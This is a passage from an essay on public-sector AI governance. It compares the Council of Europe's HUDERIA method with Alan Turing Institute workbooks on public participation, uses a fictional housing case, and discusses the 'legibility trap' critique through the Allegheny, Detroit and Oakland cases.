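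GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored roughly 50 to 57% overall, and their results varied considerably when the researchers repeated the test. On the questions with fixed answers, they were worst at detecting that someone had violated an obligation, which is a worrying weakness in a tool for finding threats to people's rights.

These scores may not hold for the stronger models companies have since released, or for other rights, since the test covers only one. Some of the errors may also come from the questions, which the human rights professionals who checked them gave average accuracy ratings of between 0.63 and 0.91. Still, the results justify the small effort of testing a model on cases that human rights lawyers have already worked through before letting it draft an assessment.

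Accountability would remain a problem even if the reasoning were competent. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civic freedoms, and the research institute Data & Society raised concerns about this while the Council was developing the method. The adopted text only partly addresses them. It recommends that a named person or body take responsibility for reducing each harm, and that organisations publish their findings. But the organisation under assessment chooses how to carry out the assessment and how far to involve affected people, and HUDERIA doesn't require it to get outside approval for the result.

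The assurance case in the 2021 proposal would at least have given outsiders a written argument to challenge. A government that wants more than voluntary good practice can use its own laws to make assessments compulsory and public, and to let a regulator reject them.

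## Public participation in public-sector AI projects

An organisation that follows HUDERIA decides for itself how far to involve the people its AI system affects. The workbooks Rincón helped write for UK civil servants cover that choice in much more detail, including whom to involve, what a project team is likely to overlook, how much control to give away, and when to consult people again.

### From one guide to eight workbooks

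The UK government's 2019 guidance covered an AI project from design to use. The Turing team's update turned it into a training course. Civil servants read about a principle and then practise it on an invented case, with help from a facilitator who has an annotated copy of the same workbook. The introduction by Leslie and colleagues covers the public sector broadly, and the other seven workbooks each focus on one field: policing for data stewardship, urban planning for the two on sustainability, transport for safety, social care for explainability, healthcare for fairness, and education for accountability. The main guidance on participation is in the two sustainability workbooks, because "sustainability" here mostly means monitoring a system's effects on people for as long as it is in use.

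*AI Fairness in Practice* by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) has the same thirteen authors as Part One of the sustainability workbook, with Rincón again second. It starts from the fact that people disagree about what fairness means, which is a reason to involve the public even if the project team is very competent. In the housing example, a statistician can measure whether the software favours long waits over medical need, but can't settle which of the two should take priority.

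The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Ministry of Justice and the Information Commissioner's Office each helped test one of these workbooks. The tests could show whether officials can follow the exercises, but not whether tenants would find the resulting consultations worth their time.

The series is built around process-based governance, a scheme for recording who does what, and when, to meet ethical aims during a project. For the housing software, the record might name the officer who checks how the software ranks disabled applicants, and the date of the next check. If the ranking goes wrong, the council can find out who was responsible. But a team can complete every entry and still make a bad decision, and this weakness matters most when the entries are about consulting people.

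### Whom to involve, and what the team can't see

In Part One, Leslie and colleagues have the team start with desk research. The team describes the planned system, lists the people it may affect, sketches the possible effects on them and judges whose claims are most pressing. The list should include people with the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects, such as age, disability and race, and people whose circumstances make them vulnerable in other ways. For example, the housing team's list should include applicants who sleep on friends' sofas, even though their housing situation is not a protected characteristic.

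The workbook's own case involves a model that picks sites for new homes. One fictional resident in the case, Nick, is a trans man in emergency accommodation who fears harassment in neighbourhoods he doesn't know. The model might choose sites in areas that are unsafe for trans people. Its data include road access, parking and distance to leisure facilities, none of which would reveal the danger.

The team then does a positionality reflection, in which members examine how their backgrounds and power limit what they notice. They consider their personal characteristics, education and work, social class, and institution. They write the team's strengths as hot air and its blind spots as sandbags on a drawing of a hot-air balloon, then list the viewpoints the team lacks. In the case study, two of the three team members live outside the borough.

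The balloon exercise is adapted from a tool by Josie Young and Feminist Internet, the group with which Rincón developed the voice assistant Syb. Rincón may have influenced the exercise, but the workbook does not credit it to any one author.

In the training workshop, participants fill in the form for fictional colleagues. On a real project they would describe their own sexuality, disabilities and childhood income, possibly in front of their manager, and some would sensibly leave things out. Leslie and colleagues recognise that rank matters, warning that a diverse team will probably make little use of its members' knowledge if those from marginalised groups are all in junior posts.

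### How much control to give away

The team then sets an engagement objective by choosing one of four levels. The choice should depend on how much harm the system could do and how much falls outside the team's own experience.

| Level | What the team does with its impact assessment | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Publishes it | The council posts the assessment online and writes to applicants |
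| Consult | Invites comments and considers them | Applicants answer a survey about the draft ranking criteria |
| Partner | Carries it out with affected people and shares the decision on whether the project is justified | Applicants and officers agree on the criteria and decide together whether the software is acceptable |
| Empower | Helps affected people carry out their own and decide whether the project is justified | A panel of applicants and tenants investigates the software and can refuse it |

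The housing software could keep a family in a single room for years, and probably nobody on the project team has been homeless. Both are reasons for partnering or empowering.

The workbook's examples give participants less power than its definitions do. To illustrate empowerment, Leslie and colleagues describe a citizens' jury that hears evidence on a city's transport software and drafts a "roadmap" for the system. They don't explain what happens if the jury doesn't want the system. In the case about building sites, the team can only recommend a level of engagement, and the council makes the final decision on the project.

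The team chooses a method after setting its objective. A citizens' jury, in which 12 to 24 people deliberate for two to seven days, can examine an issue in depth but may miss the range of local opinion. A survey is cheap, but the team's questions may limit in advance what people can discuss. Some people will need childcare, payment or transport to take part. If the team lacks the money or time for the level of participation that the risks call for, it should explain its compromise in writing. This is honest, but it also lets a hurried council settle for a survey as long as it records why.

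### Going back to the work

The team repeats its assessment during design, during development and after the system goes live, reconsidering each time whom to involve. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) shows why by continuing the case about building sites.

The fictional borough wants 10,000 new homes in ten years, half of them affordable. Under the original proposal, a model would classify every local site as suitable or unsuitable. Officials would review the suitable sites and hold one public consultation. The council would then approve sites in advance without consulting neighbours about each development. A developer who heard nothing within two working weeks could treat an application as approved.

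A citizens' panel takes part in the first assessment. The council then restores the consultation with neighbours and agrees to start in a small area. During development, the team finds that the model is rejecting sites with a lot of green or public space, which leaves too few for the housing target, so the team removes that feature from the model. A citizens' jury takes part in the second assessment, but the team responds to the change only by promising to monitor problems closely. After launch, a developer applies to build on a community garden.

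Other problems come from outside the model. For example, a leisure centre has closed but is still in the old data. Or a new planning policy allows developers to turn commercial buildings into homes, and landlords stop renewing the leases of local shops.

Trainees must decide whether to update the model or withdraw it. If they update it, the green-space feature returns and the data improve, but shops keep losing their premises and residents still dispute what "affordable" means. If they withdraw it, the council consults residents on that definition and on which commercial sites to protect, but housebuilding returns to its old pace, which puts the target at risk.

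The case shows how a single early consultation can go out of date, since the residents on the panel assessed a model that included green space and the council launched one that didn't. Because the case is invented, it can't show that engagement works.

### Deliberation and power

Some disagreements in the case are about values, such as whether faster housebuilding justifies less contact between the council and residents. The Alan Turing Institute recommends deliberation for these disagreements and sets out its preconditions. Participants should consider everyone's interests impartially, mean what they say, argue consistently and treat one another as equals. Nobody should coerce anyone, and everyone with a stake and something to contribute should be included. A claim about values should succeed through "the unforced strength of the better or more compelling argument". These preconditions are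 close to the thinking of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom the workbook cites.

Real meetings rarely satisfy these conditions, and the workbook acknowledges that dominant groups often steer the discussion. It recommends training and technical help for people who have lacked access to them. It also treats the ideals as a way to spot what is going wrong in a discussion, citing *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for policymakers that the Turing produced with the Global Partnership on AI. Rincón is the seventh of the guide's nine authors.

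Training won't remove the whole problem. A planning officer is used to giving reasons in a form that other officers accept, whereas a tenant may describe what happened to the neighbours when the council demolished their estate. A facilitator listening for arguments could easily treat that account as background.

### What the Council of Europe kept

The Turing team's 2021 proposal to the Council of Europe recommended comprehensive engagement for high-risk systems and named transgender people among those to involve. The HUDERIA text that the Council of Europe adopted keeps much of the proposed process, with the same sequence of stakeholder analysis, positionality reflection, objective, method and implementation. Its two main questions about positionality match those in the Turing workbook almost word for word.

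The adopted text differs in how firmly it calls for any of this. It says that "a decision on whether to run this step can be considered". The sequence is only illustrative, and the authorities or project teams decide what to do. The April 2026 edition also lacks the detailed questions and sample methods meant to help teams carry out the step.

The adopted text also describes the people to involve in general terms, as those at disproportionate risk, those who are particularly vulnerable and those with little influence over the system. Trans people can fall under all three. General wording suits a document for many countries, and no list of groups would be complete. But the teams that most need a prompt to consider trans people, those that have never thought about them, won't get one from this wording.

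"Empowerment" has also changed meaning. In the Turing workbook, it means letting people decide whether a project is justified. In HUDERIA, it means attending to people's age and accessibility needs and building their capacity to take part, so a council could do everything HUDERIA lists under empowerment and still make the whole decision itself.

This reflects a difference in purpose. HUDERIA presents engagement mainly as a way to get better information for the risk assessment, though it also mentions trust and transparency as benefits. In Part One of the workbook, Leslie and colleagues also treat engagement as a matter of democratic legitimacy. A team's belief that it already knows enough is a reason to skip engagement if the purpose is to gather information, but not if people are entitled to a say in decisions about their lives.

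### Does participation improve decisions?

The practical argument for participation has four premises:

1. Affected people know of harms that project teams miss.
2. Engagement can bring this knowledge out.
3. Teams will act on what they hear.
4. Decisions improve as a result.

The interviews about voice assistants suggest that affected people know things teams don't. Likewise, testing a speech-generating device's audio would not have revealed that other people don't wait for its user to finish typing. But affected people don't know everything. A housing applicant knows her own place in the queue but not whether the software ranks people like her lower on average, and the council needs data to find that out.

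Whether engagement brings the knowledge out depends on who is in the room. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed 22 documents about three American cases. One is a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to score families when somebody reports suspected child maltreatment. The county reported six community meetings about the project. The external stakeholders named in an evaluation were caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, among others. Families whose data the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents. Researchers who did speak to affected families heard them object to the treatment of poverty as a sign of danger to a child, but the official documents never treat that objection as a question about the design. (Some families may have attended without the county recording it.)

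The premise that teams will act is the weakest. Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, and years of organised opposition followed. In September 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it, but the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena also cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participatory AI, which found that most projects consulted people without giving them any power over the result.

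None of the three cases shows whether public participation leads to better decisions, because none compares a project's results with and without it. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from a study of the Allegheny tool. It found that the tool's scores alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate at which reports went forward for investigation, and that workers who used their own judgment reduced it to 9%. This suggests that knowledge of people's circumstances can improve results when those who have it can overrule the software, although the workers were employees rather than parents, so the study isn't direct evidence for public participation.

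### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena argue that better-run meetings won't close the gap between hearing people and acting on what they say. A public body accounts for participation through records such as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports, and it sets the categories before anyone speaks. A request for stronger data security fits those categories, but a request not to use the system doesn't, nor does an account of what decades of surveillance have done to a neighbourhood. The public body can therefore document a great deal of participation while losing the contributions that would have limited its power. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify society to administer it.

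Oakland, California, was a partial exception. Under its surveillance ordinance, the city council may approve a new technology only after considering a privacy commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute this exception to four conditions: a power of refusal that existed before any particular consultation, a reviewing body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the public body, and yearly reporting. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and plaintiffs in a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to give it documents it had requested.

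The paper is persuasive about Allegheny, where official documents show whom the county counted as the community, but less so about Detroit. Its claim that the record turned Petty's testimony into one preference among others rests on a report by WDET, a local radio station, rather than the council's minutes. Losing a vote is also different from being ignored, and one councillor defended the contract on behalf of victims of crime, who are affected people too. Pandey and Saxena also claim that repeatedly getting no response damages people's sense of themselves as political agents. This is plausible, but they interviewed nobody, and their main evidence is Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted".

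The best reply to them is that records can also limit a public body's power. If the form has a place for "don't use this system", journalists, councillors and courts can ask how the agency responded. Pandey and Saxena themselves want agencies to publish such demands. The Turing workbooks go some way towards this, since their assessment starts with the question of whether AI is the right solution and their case study allows for withdrawal. But the workbooks can't give anyone outside the organisation the power to make it listen. That power has to come from a law, or from a promise the organisation would find hard to break.

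The housing council could promise, before it convenes any residents, not to buy the software without their panel's consent. Some people would reasonably object that thirty unelected residents shouldn't be able to overrule councillors who answer to the whole electorate. The council could instead promise to publish the panel's objections in the residents' own words and answer each one before it votes. It would need to make either promise before signing a contract with the supplier, because afterwards a refusal would cost money and the people who signed would have a reason to explain it away.
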